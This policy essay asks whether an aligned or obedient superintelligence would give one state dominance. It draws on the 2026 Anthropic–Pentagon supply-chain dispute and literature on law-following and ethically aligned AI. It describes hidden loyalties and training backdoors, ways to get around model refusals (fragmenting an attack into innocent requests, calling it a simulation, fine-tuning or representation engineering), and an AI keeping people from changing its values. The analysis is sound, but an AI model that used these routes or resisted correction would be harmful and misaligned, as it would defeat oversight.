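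AI developers have wealth and expertise but not yet military power, so a laboratory in 2026 could not resist a government that sent marshals to its data centers. Segal wants a predictable balance between firms and the state, and he cites the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon as evidence that none exists. He warns that officials who overstep would slow innovation and damage foreign trust in American technology, but he leaves open which side should govern AI.

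### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept its prohibitions on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

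Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the appeals court's account of the dispute. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he met Anthropic's Dario Amodei and gave him until February 27 to accept that language. Anthropic refused on February 26.

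The government did much more than find another supplier. In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts that President Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports that no American company had publicly received this designation before. Within hours of the punishment, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon.

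Anthropic argued that AI models aren't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates people's rights. The government replied that private companies shouldn't be able to constrain military action, and that the restrictions could disable military systems during an operation. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) supported the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He argued that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but a supplier that the military depends on shouldn't reserve control over lawful uses of its technology.

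Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, that the case split because the Pentagon had invoked two laws. Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other in Washington.

In California, Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 and called the measures "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her view that Claude is "no riskier to the national security" than any other black-box model. She also saw a contradiction in the government's conduct. Days before he called the company a risk, Hegseth had proposed making it supply its technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the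 president compel companies to serve national defense.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* traces the difference to the wording of the two laws. The law at issue in California concerns what an "adversary" might do to a military system, while the law at issue in Washington covers "any person", so the majority didn't need to find malice. The majority also held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on AI safety.

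Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the models after deployment. The majority still thought it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory push updates. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges pointed to an agency where Claude had declined to help researchers with some of their questions, and to a possible operation that Anthropic had said would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required malicious intent.

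On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear it. The California injunction and the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld both remain in effect. On November 20, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the department wasn't using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

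Nobody in this dispute tried to seize power. Anthropic stated its two limits openly, and refusing a customer is very different from turning a system against the state. But the Pentagon argued in court that it couldn't rely on a system it had bought, because the developer's choices in training might keep the system from doing what commanders wanted. The Pentagon would have to act on the control assumption, and it rejected that assumption for a system far weaker than a superintelligence.

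### What the government could do

Defenders of the dominance claim can reply that governments have law, money and force, and that a laboratory has nothing comparable. This is true in 2026, but it might not be true of a laboratory with a superintelligence. That would depend on which of these powers the government used and when.

The government could legally compel a developer to give it the right to use a system for any lawful purpose, but it still wouldn't know what the system had learned in training. If officials forced an unwilling developer to retrain the model, they would have to trust the developer's work without being able to inspect it.

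Lawsuits also take time. More than eight months after Hegseth's formal determination of March 3, the courts still hadn't resolved the challenge to it, and Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months might be decisive. But a government doesn't always have to wait for a case to end, and in April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the challenge went on.

Procurement gives the government less leverage than one might expect. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On November 19 the company raised $81.3 billion, about 400 times as much, by listing its shares, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Anthropic's exclusion from procurement also scares off other customers, and the company estimates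 its losses in the billions, but the exclusion evidently didn't stop investors.

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because OpenAI was willing to take its place. If one laboratory were so far ahead that its system could defeat a great power, the government would have no comparable supplier and would have to accept the laboratory's terms or go without the system.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If there are three suppliers and each has a 10 percent chance of hiding a loyalty in its system, the chance that all three have done so is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, but the chance that at least one has is about 27 percent. Using several suppliers therefore protects well against total capture as long as the systems without a hidden loyalty can contain the one that has it. A superintelligence of the kind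 the dominance claim describes could defeat all the others together, in which case having several suppliers would give no protection.

The government could take the system from an unwilling company by force if it acted early. Soldiers could occupy the data center, and a court could jail the executives. Once the system could defeat a foreign army, it would be too late, because the company could use the system to resist. The government would therefore need to know in advance that the system was approaching that point, and the company would be the first to find out.

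Nationalization would remove the rogue chief executive. Aschenbrenner's government-led project would be close to nationalization. But the same engineers would probably train the system, so a hidden loyalty could survive the change of ownership, and officials would still need a way to find it.

Nationalization would also move the danger of capture from a company to the executive branch. A president who controlled the only superintelligence would have both the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues worry about and lawful command of the armed forces. An outside developer can at least refuse an order, go to court and make its objections public, as Anthropic did. An official who objected inside a classified project could lose the job without anyone hearing why.

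Companies should not decide how armies use their weapons. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, so a supplier's veto over lawful operations is hard to defend in a democracy. The difficulty is deciding who checks that the operations are lawful. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, told the D.C. Circuit in October that its ruling would let any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also warned that developers would become reluctant to build in safeguards.

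Close supervision has the best chance of making the system answer to the government without just changing who might abuse it. Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and give several parties access to the strongest models. For this to restrain a president as well as a company, some of the supervisors would have to answer to Congress or the courts. Supervision also depends on techniques for finding hidden loyalties in very capable systems, so it needs some progress on alignment.

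### Who commands and who dominates

Writers who call a superintelligence "American" can mean that any one of four parties commands it, and in each case a different party holds the advantage abroad.

| Who commands the system | How it could happen | At home | Advantage abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful government | Law and working supervision | Courts, legislators and voters can still overrule the operators | The state, as the dominance claim supposes |
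| Leader | A loyal AI workforce, or sole control of a national project | Nobody can overrule the leader | The country, for the leader's purposes |
| Company | Exclusive access or a hidden loyalty | The government needs the company's consent, or falls | The company, which may share it, sell it or keep it |
| Insider | A hidden loyalty or stolen access | Government and company may both be unaware | The insider, or a foreign government the insider serves |

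Whether the system answers to the government or to its developers changes the odds less for foreigners than for citizens. In the first invented chain of probabilities above, there is a 0.7 chance that the system obeys its operators and a 0.8 chance that the operators answer to the government. The chance that a lawful government ends up dominant is about 0.22, and the chance that someone captures an obedient system is 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14.

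Suppose that in half of those captures a leader takes over the state, and that this leader is as likely as the lawful government to bid for dominance and succeed. That adds 0.07 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.03, to the chance that the country dominates, bringing it to about 0.25. A rival has to plan for the 0.25. Someone who wants the country to win for the sake of democracy can count only the 0.22 as success, and has to weigh that against the whole 0.14 chance of capture, including the cases in which nobody abroad is conquered.

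## Whether an ethically aligned superintelligence would serve a bid for dominance

An obedient superintelligence is worth capturing because it would work for whoever held it. One with good values might refuse to work for a usurper, which is a good reason to want one. But it might also refuse a lawful government that ordered it to subdue another country. So even if engineers solved alignment in the ethical sense, their state might be unable to use the system to dominate other countries.

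So the dominance claim needs a particular kind of alignment, and success at ethical alignment instead could make the claim false. How much this matters depends on whether anyone will build an ethically aligned superintelligence and whether a determined government could get around its ethical constraints.

### The trade-off between misalignment and misuse

In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a dilemma about AI that surpasses humans in virtually every cognitive ability. They call this AGI, though it is closer to superintelligence. Such a system may take control of humanity if it is misaligned, and if it is aligned with a few people, they may use it to take control themselves. The second danger, like a coup by a company or a leader, depends on some success with alignment.

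To the rival, a bid for dominance would look like misuse. Writers who worry about misuse therefore rely on the control assumption too, but they tend to say so. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the case for racing rests on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; a state that successfully controls it while its competitors do not will gain a decisive strategic advantage; national security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other state is racing or will. The second assumption includes control explicitly, so readers can dispute it. The paper also lists takeover by a misaligned system and misuse of an aligned one as separate risks, so someone who dismisses one still has to address the other.

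Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung define alignment as agreement between a system's goals and those of some group, A, to make clear whom an aligned system would serve. The goals of people outside A don't count. If A is the American government, everyone in China is outside it, and so are most Americans. If A contains every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is outside it.

They use this definition to correct an argument by the philosopher Friederich, who holds that a completely aligned AGI by definition does what its operators want, so alignment brings a danger of misuse. They reply that this follows only if A excludes someone. They still find a trade-off between alignment and the risk of misuse plausible in practice, because the techniques that could align a system with everyone could also realign it with a few people.

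A bid for dominance needs a system aligned with a small group of people. A system aligned with everyone would give a family in Shanghai the same weight as a family in Chicago, so it would help conquer China only if it judged that people in general would be better off, which is a much harder condition to meet than the president wanting it.

Alignment also comes in degrees. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a partly aligned system might be obedient enough for a single catastrophic misuse while remaining nearly as likely as before to take over. A surprise attack on a rival's nuclear forces would be one such misuse. But dominance would last for years, during which the government's aims would change.

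A system is statically aligned with a state if its goals match the state's goals now, and dynamically aligned if they keep matching as the state's goals change. Suppose a government has its system cripple a rival's economy, and then makes peace. A statically aligned system might continue, since crippling the economy was the goal it shared with the government during the war. Only a dynamically aligned one would reliably stop. A state that wanted to govern an empire would need dynamic alignment, which also allows longer and more sophisticated misuse than static alignment does.

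### An order to disarm a rival

Suppose a president orders a superintelligence to disable a rival's nuclear forces without warning. The rival hasn't attacked anyone and isn't about to. To carry out the order, the system would have to break into command networks, direct weapons at mobile launchers and find every missile submarine at sea.

An obedient system might warn the president that an enemy submarine could survive and retaliate, but it would still attack if the president confirmed the order.

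A law-following system ordered to help with a bid for dominance would first have to work out whether the order was legal. *Law-Following AI* (2025), a law review article, argues that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which treat the law as a risk to manage. A henchman may break few laws, just as a drug smuggler may keep to the speed limit to avoid being stopped, but it will break one whenever doing so benefits the people it works for on balance.

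Requiring AI agents to follow the law seems most useful in government. A human officer who receives an unlawful order may fear prison or disgrace, or may have a conscience. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent aligned only with its operators' intentions would lack these motives by default. Lawsuits and prosecutions after the fact restrain officials less than they restrain private citizens, because officials can often claim immunity or hope for a pardon. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore calls for verification that AI agents will obey the law, even under contrary instructions, before anyone gives them government power.

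O'Keefe and colleagues present law-following as an alternative to giving a system moral values. Laws have democratic legitimacy, they come from a short list of recognized sources, and there are procedures for settling what they mean. No list of moral principles is as widely recognized. Law-following is therefore an attractive answer to the question of whose ethics an ethical superintelligence would have.

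But whether the system refused to disarm the rival would depend on which laws its designers chose for it to follow. *Law-Following AI* leaves that choice open but gives priority to central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law. A system that followed only the builder's domestic law might check whether the president had the authority to give the order, and have no further reason to protect a foreign country's missiles. If its designers added treaties that restrict the use of force, it would have to decide whether the attack counted as self-defense, and the government's lawyers would presumably argue that it did.

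O'Keefe and colleagues would also let a law-following system take some legal risk, so it needn't refuse every action that might be illegal. One way they discuss to judge the risk is to predict what a court would decide. This method is sensible for a contract or a search warrant, but less helpful for a surprise attack, which would be over before any court could rule on it.

A system could also obey every law and still produce the result the law was meant to prevent. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes a thought experiment about an AI system that has all the world's laws and financial information and the goal of maximizing profit legally. The expected result is a series of novel hacks, some beyond human comprehension. A system ordered to maximize military advantage legally might similarly find a sequence of individually lawful purchases, patents and software updates that left the rival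 unable to launch.

To rule this out, the system would have to treat the law as binding rather than as an obstacle. *Superintelligence and Law* describes whether researchers can build such a system as an open question, partly because AI agents tend to find shortcuts through whatever test people set them. The article also predicts that AI will help produce legal doctrine. A government's AI might then write the legal opinion that the same government's AI weapons follow.

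*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critically examines the proposal on legal and technical grounds, including its central idea that AI agents could have legal duties without being legal persons. The technical question matters more for a bid for dominance, because a state could train a system to refuse illegal orders without settling its legal status, and settling that status would not make the training work.

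An ethically aligned system would consider the people of both countries and would probably refuse to attack. But people disagree about what is ethical. A system that ruled out unprovoked attacks on principle would refuse regardless of how many submarines might survive, while one that compared consequences would need to consider that number and could in some circumstances decide to attack.

The three systems differ more clearly once the order changes.

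| Situation | Obedient system | Law-following system | Ethically aligned system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president orders an unprovoked attack | Attacks | Refuses only if the laws it follows forbid the attack | Probably refuses |
| A general orders the same attack without authority | Attacks, if the general is its operator | Refuses | Probably refuses |
| The rival is about to launch its missiles | Attacks when ordered | Probably attacks, as self-defense | May attack, if that would save lives |
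| After a victory, the president orders it to cancel the rival's elections | Cancels them | Depends on whose law it follows | Probably refuses |

The law-following system is a good guard against a rogue general but may be a poor one against a president whose lawyers can find legal grounds for an order. It might be close to ideal for a state that wants dominance, since it would protect the government at home and could still be used abroad. The state itself would choose which laws the system follows, and that choice would determine whether the system protects foreigners.

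### A system that belongs to nobody

Symbiosis is a more radical alternative, in which a society builds a superintelligence that has some goals of its own and is not aligned with any particular person's wishes. It would help people meet their needs, respect their rights and resist anyone who tried to take it over. Universities and constitutional courts are rough precedents, because both have norms that protect them from powerful people who want to use them.

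No president could expect an ethically aligned superintelligence to obey an order to disarm a rival. A country might still gain influence through such a system. If it brought very fast growth, democracies could offer a share of that growth to countries that adopted democratic rights. This would resemble European Union enlargement more than conquest, and it would work only with countries that wanted to join.

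The difficulty is that the builders could make a superintelligence obey them instead of acting on its own ethics. If they built an obedient system first, intending to make it independent later, they would have to give up more power than anyone had ever held. Building an independent system from the start avoids the temptation to keep that power, but engineers could not rely on its obedience if they got its goals wrong.

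### Whether intelligence brings good values with it

If every superintelligence would work out what was right and then do it, no state could build an obedient one, whatever its engineers intended, and a bid for dominance could succeed only if it happened to be morally right.

Bostrom (2012) proposes the opposite view in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis holds, with some caveats, that nearly any level of intelligence could be combined with nearly any final goal. People usually cite it as a reason to fear superintelligence, since a highly intelligent system might have a goal as worthless as making as many paperclips as possible. But an advocate of dominance also needs something like this thesis to be true, because it allows a highly intelligent system to have whatever goals the president has.

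In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung defends the thesis against two objections. One is that moral reasoning develops along with other kinds of reasoning, so a system that surpassed us at everything else would surpass us at ethics too. Supporters point to psychopaths, whose moral deficits seem to go with other cognitive deficits. They add that if humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to as well.

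Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be able to change its own goals but denies that it would have a motive to. A system judges a proposed change of goals by the goals it already has, and by that standard the change will usually look bad. Suppose a system's only final goal is to carry out the president's orders. It might be able to explain very well why disarming the rival is wrong, and still do it if ordered to. It would have no reason to acquire scruples, because they would make it carry out fewer orders.

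People sometimes change their deepest goals, so the analogy with humans can support either side. Dung suggests that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which we don't revise, or that AI systems may differ from us.

The other objection assumes that there are objective moral truths (moral realism), that we can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it (a strong form of moral internalism). If all three are true, a superintelligence would know what was right and be motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65 percent of metaethicists accepted or leaned toward realism, and 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism. The argument requires both, so at most 41 percent could accept it, and probably fewer, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

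Someone who accepted all three positions still couldn't safely infer that the system would behave well. Dung reads internalism as a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. On that reading, internalism doesn't rule out a system that says killing is wrong and then kills without hesitation. A strong internalist would just conclude that the system hadn't really judged killing to be wrong.

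Dung also argues from the way engineers build AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to maximize a reward that someone else has specified, and it can become very good at maximizing something pointless. Some game-playing systems, for example, have circled endlessly to collect points instead of playing as intended. He leaves open whether a superintelligence could get its abilities from training on any reward. If it couldn't, its abilities would put some limits on its goals, though it is hard to see why those limits would rule out obedience to a government.

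Goertzel, in *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, is more hopeful. He proposes that an AGI would probably adopt human values genuinely if people taught it those values interactively as its intelligence grew toward the human level. If it then repeatedly modified itself, he proposes, it would end up roughly where a population of humans would if they kept increasing their own intelligence. He grants that neither thesis is close to proven but considers both more solid than Bostrom's.

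If Goertzel is right, misalignment is less of a danger, but the rival may not be much safer. Human values include patriotism, loyalty to comrades and a willingness to fight for one's country, and a system that learned its values from the officers of a military laboratory might adopt those. His theses would protect the rival only if humans became less willing to conquer one another as they grew wiser. Rendall and colleagues say it is philosophically contested whether sufficiently intelligent creatures would converge on the same moral insights.

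It seems unlikely, then, that intelligence alone would make a superintelligence refuse to attack. Somebody would have to design it to refuse.

### What developers train their systems to refuse

AI companies already build systems that are partly obedient and partly independent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe how developers train language models to be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful model follows the user's instructions, while a harmless one withholds dangerous outputs even from a user who wants them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also note that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, would refuse some requests even from its designers. According to *Law-Following AI*, frontier companies also instruct their agents to follow the law.

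It is much less clear that such rules would stop a government. A cyberattack on a rival's nuclear command might violate neither of Anthropic's two limits on military use if officers approved each step. A contract also binds only its parties, so a state that disliked one company's terms could go to another company, as the Pentagon did.

Refusals trained into a model remain wherever it is deployed, which makes them a stronger safeguard but also a bigger problem for the customer. A government that treats Claude's refusal to answer a few researchers' questions as a supply-chain risk would hardly tolerate a superintelligence that might refuse to fight.

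The companies have mixed incentives. Customers pay for systems that do what they ask, and few want one that resists them. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests over humanity's, and warn that states that don't put power first are likely to lose influence to those that do.

The methods that produce refusals can also remove them. One such method is constitutional AI, in which a language model generates the feedback that developers use for training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote its creators as acknowledging that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". A better technique for instilling values is useful to anyone who wants to shape a system's values, including a government that wants a more aggressive system.

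### How a government might get its attack anyway

A defender of the dominance claim could grant that the system has good values and still expect it to help. If the alternative is dictatorship or endless nuclear danger, a good system might judge the primacy of one state to be the least bad outcome. Some people already hold this view. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish racing out of national self-interest from racing because one's own victory would be better for the world, for instance because a democracy is less likely to abuse its power. Amodei, among others, argues that democracies should win the race.

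A system that compared consequences could favor attacking on fairly ordinary estimates. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 40 percent chance of one submarine surviving the attack, and that it would then kill 10 million people. The expected death toll is 4 million, not counting anyone else the attack might kill. Suppose also that leaving the rival armed risks a later war that would kill 100 million. The system would then favor attacking if it put the chance of that war above 4 percent. Two equally decent systems would give their presidents opposite answers if one estimated the chance at 3 percent and the other at 5.

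An impartial system should also give the same answer to anyone who asks. If a Chinese laboratory built an equally good system with the same information, it would agree with the American one about which country, if either, ought to prevail. At least one of the two governments would then have a superintelligence that wouldn't help it win. So the first state to build an ethical superintelligence would dominate only if it also deserved to, a condition that the dominance claim leaves out.

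Even the favored state might not get all the help it wants. The system could help it stay ahead of a dictatorship but refuse to help it give orders to India, which would give the system a veto over the state's foreign policy. A defender who relies on this reply concedes that ethical alignment isn't enough, because the state also needs the system to judge its bid morally justified and can't control that judgment.

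A government could also hide its purpose by misleading the system or giving it only pieces of the plan. It could ask one copy to detect submarines for a rescue service, another to write intrusion software for an exercise, and a third to improve the defense of American cities. Each request would look innocent, and officers could combine the results. They could also describe the real attack as a simulation. According to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, people already get around the refusals of current models by exploiting conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness, and as of 2025 they saw no solution in sight.

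Hiding a war plan from the system might well work if it is only somewhat more capable than people, but it gets harder as capability rises. A superintelligence that could find a hidden submarine from faint traces in the water could presumably infer a war plan from a set of odd requests. If it learned that its operators sometimes lied about their plans, it might also start refusing honest orders, including orders to defend the country.

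Someone would also have to know the whole plan. If only human officers knew it, the attack would be limited by human planning, and superhuman planning was much of what the state wanted from the system. If another AI system did the planning, that system would have to know the purpose and go along with it. The deception would end with the attack, and once the deceived system discovered what it had helped to do, it could refuse to help rule the defeated country.

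Tricking the system therefore depends on keeping it ignorant. A state that relied on tricks would need a kind of controllable capability, which it could divide up and keep uninformed, and a planner that was either human or obedient. It could also avoid ethical refusals by using narrow tools, such as submarine detectors, which can't refuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung similarly say that a system with little agency removes one obstacle to misuse. But a state using narrow tools would struggle against a rival with a general system.

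A government with a copy of the model might retrain it to stop refusing. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that tiny amounts of further training can overwrite the tendencies that companies instill, which makes current safeguards look superficial. A government could also use representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activations to make it, for example, less honest or more inclined to seek power. If it lacked the experts to do this, it could coerce the company's designers.

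Legislators could try to prevent this. *Law-Following AI* suggests that anyone who wants to deploy an AI agent in government should first have to show that it follows the law. It also considers technical measures to keep AI henchmen off large-scale computing infrastructure. Like audits for hidden loyalties, these rules would need someone outside the executive to enforce them.

This reply is hard to answer for systems like those of 2026, but it might not hold for a superintelligence. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AGI that consistently tried to resist misuse would mostly succeed, because it would be more capable than the people trying to misuse it. They allow that a backdoor planted during training might still get past it. Without such a backdoor, the government would have to remove the system's ethical values before it became able to protect them.

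A superintelligence that could keep people from changing its ethical values would pose a different danger, because those values may be wrong and nobody could fix them. For this reason, many safety researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it. But a government that can correct a system's values can also replace them and turn the system into a weapon. Katzke and Futerman would have certain principles override the operators' instructions. Those principles are a safeguard only if the designers get them right before the system is too capable to change.

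Removing a superintelligence's ethics would not make it obey the government. It might pursue a goal that neither the company nor the government gave it. The government would still have to ensure that the system kept obeying as it grew more capable, which is the unsolved problem of intent alignment.

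## Turning a controlled system into national power

Suppose a government has solved that problem too. Its superintelligence obeys its operators, the operators answer to the law, and the system will fight when they tell it to. Someone still has to turn the system's advice into weapons, wealth or influence, and most of the mechanisms Stokes lists, such as faster growth and new military capabilities, take time to work. Several analysts think rivals could use that time to avoid being dominated. If they are right, dominance requires more than alignment.

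### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

In his chapter for Perry World House, Fearon argues that even a state with a superintelligence would find it extremely hard to escape the threat of nuclear retaliation. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that act for themselves, so in effect he grants that the state controls its system. The state could then escape retaliation either by destroying an enemy's whole arsenal in a first strike or by building a nearly perfect defense.

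A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons almost simultaneously, which involves thousands of uncertain steps. For example, if 1,000 independent steps must all work and each is 99.9 percent reliable, the chance of complete success is 0.999^1000, or about 37 percent. The attacker could raise that chance by aiming several weapons at each target. But Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the odds of success, because nobody can rehearse such an attack and any simulation would depend on guesses about the enemy.

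Meanwhile, the enemy would make the attack harder, even without AGI. It could air-gap its command systems from outside networks, build decoys, and choose its moves by tossing coins, which a superintelligence couldn't predict without information it doesn't have. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could keep their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. A country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small bombs into the other side's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

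Fearon uses North Korea as an example of a state protected by deterrence. It has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He compares conventional wars between major powers to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A superintelligence could make a state much stronger in conventional war without making its leaders any more willing to lose a city.

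*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the opposite view. In its model, AGI aligned with the leading state brings absolute domination and leaves the other side no second strike. For comparison, it calculates how large a prize, V, would make a nuclear first strike just worth attempting:

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike succeeds, D is the destruction that follows if it fails, and I is the cost of the attempt. If I is small, a state 90 percent sure of success would attack for a prize worth a ninth of D, while a state 50 percent sure would need a prize as large as D. The disagreement with Fearon is mostly about how much AGI could raise π and whether anyone could know its value.

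Fearon's argument depends on the enemy having time to adapt. To overcome this, an AI system would have to find and disable an arsenal before the enemy could change how it hides and commands its weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this a real danger, because autonomous weapons might knock out command posts very quickly and AI might locate submarines and warheads. Fearon accepts that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against forces that stayed as they are, and he offers no counterargument to the possibility of an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. His argument makes a successful first strike look very unlikely against a state that has had time to prepare, but it does not fully support his conclusion that AGI "will not lead to repeal of the nuclear revolution."

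### How much the first mover would gain

Nuclear deterrence doesn't prevent all conflicts. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear powers have disputes that they wouldn't risk a nuclear war over. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even in these conflicts the first state with AGI would gain less than people expect. AGI could make better and faster decisions, but he sees limits to the value of both improvements.

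Better decisions help less against an unpredictable enemy. If one player hides a coin in either hand at random, even a genius guesses right only half the time. Weisiger cites the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. Had the Allies understood sooner, they could have encircled the attacking army. He thinks even the best plan an AGI might have identified would still have been a gamble.

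Production limits how much an army can gain from faster decisions. In Ukraine, both sides have answered drones with jamming and netting, and Weisiger argues that no system survives long under so much firepower. An army that fought at machine speed would also lose equipment faster, so its advantage would depend on how quickly factories could replace what it lost. Fearon similarly argues that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and thousands of small decisions about how to use it.

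Aschenbrenner assumes that robots will build and run the factories, which would remove this bottleneck. The claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that superintelligence would fast-track military innovation is not enough by itself, because new weapons have to be manufactured as well as designed.

Weisiger is less convincing about cyberattacks. He says an AGI would have no reliable way around air-gapping, but investigators generally believe that Stuxnet reached Iran's centrifuges on a removable drive carried across such a gap. He does consider cyberspace the area where AGI is most likely to outperform people by a wide margin. Fearon agrees that a one-sided advantage there could greatly help conventional forces, at least in the short run.

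### Diffusion, procurement and theft

In the South China Morning Post interview *China vs. USA* (2026), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, says he thinks Americans are preparing for an "innovation sprint" toward AGI when they should be preparing for a "diffusion marathon", in which national power depends on how well a country spreads AI through its economy over decades. He points out that electrification didn't raise American productivity until four decades after the first electric dynamo.

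In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) explain why such gains take so long. A factory that merely replaced its steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The main benefits came after owners rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor. Armed forces also took decades to electrify, and they depended on civilian industry. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but Russia's electrical industry was too weak for it to take full advantage of them. Russian electricity production per person didn't reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

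Slow diffusion doesn't rule out dominance. Ding and Dafoe argue that it favors countries with a strong industrial base and that laggards don't inevitably catch up. But the country that came out ahead might not be the one that built the first superintelligence. In Senate testimony, Ding (2023) said that his work on economic growth applies less to other routes to national security, and that putting innovation first may be right for military power.

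A more basic difficulty is that a superintelligence, unlike electricity, might itself redesign every workplace in the country and write the software for it. If so, the diffusion bottleneck could disappear. RAND has modeled a similar scenario, called "decisive economic advantage", in which better AI, wider use and reinvestment reinforce one another until rivals can no longer catch up.

Procurement delays armed forces further. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief puts the American lead over China in frontier models at two to three months and says that the US military can take more than a year to certify a vendor and its model. On those figures, China would have an equally good model at least nine months before American forces could use theirs.

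Rivals can also catch up through espionage. One method is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to help companies defend against it. An obedient system might be as useful to foreigners who steal it as to someone who uses it to seize power at home.

For each bottleneck, the table lists the premise that would remove it and the work people would then have to hand over.

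| Bottleneck | Premise about AI | What the system would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation by the enemy | It acts before the enemy can change its forces or tactics | Choose targets and revise plans |
| Production | Robots can build and run factories | Run the arms industry |
| Diffusion | It can reorganize workplaces by itself | Manage much of the economy |
| Procurement | It can prove quickly that a design is safe | Certify weapons, including its own |
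| Espionage | It detects theft faster than spies can steal | Watch the state's own networks and staff |

### Fast and slow conversion

A state that accepts all five premises can turn capability into power quickly, but only if it hands research, production and operations to the system with little human review. If people stay in charge of checking the work, rivals have time to respond. The more a strategist relies on speed to answer Fearon, Weisiger and Ding, the more the case for dominance depends on alignment.

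The Pentagon has issued conflicting instructions. In a January memo on AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (The memo doesn't define "alignment", which might partly mean agreement among offices.) The memo calls for the military to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release, sets up a board that can waive any requirement not written into law, and includes a project for "turning intel into weapons in hours not years". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth including barriers in testing and evaluation among the "operational risks" that the department is removing.

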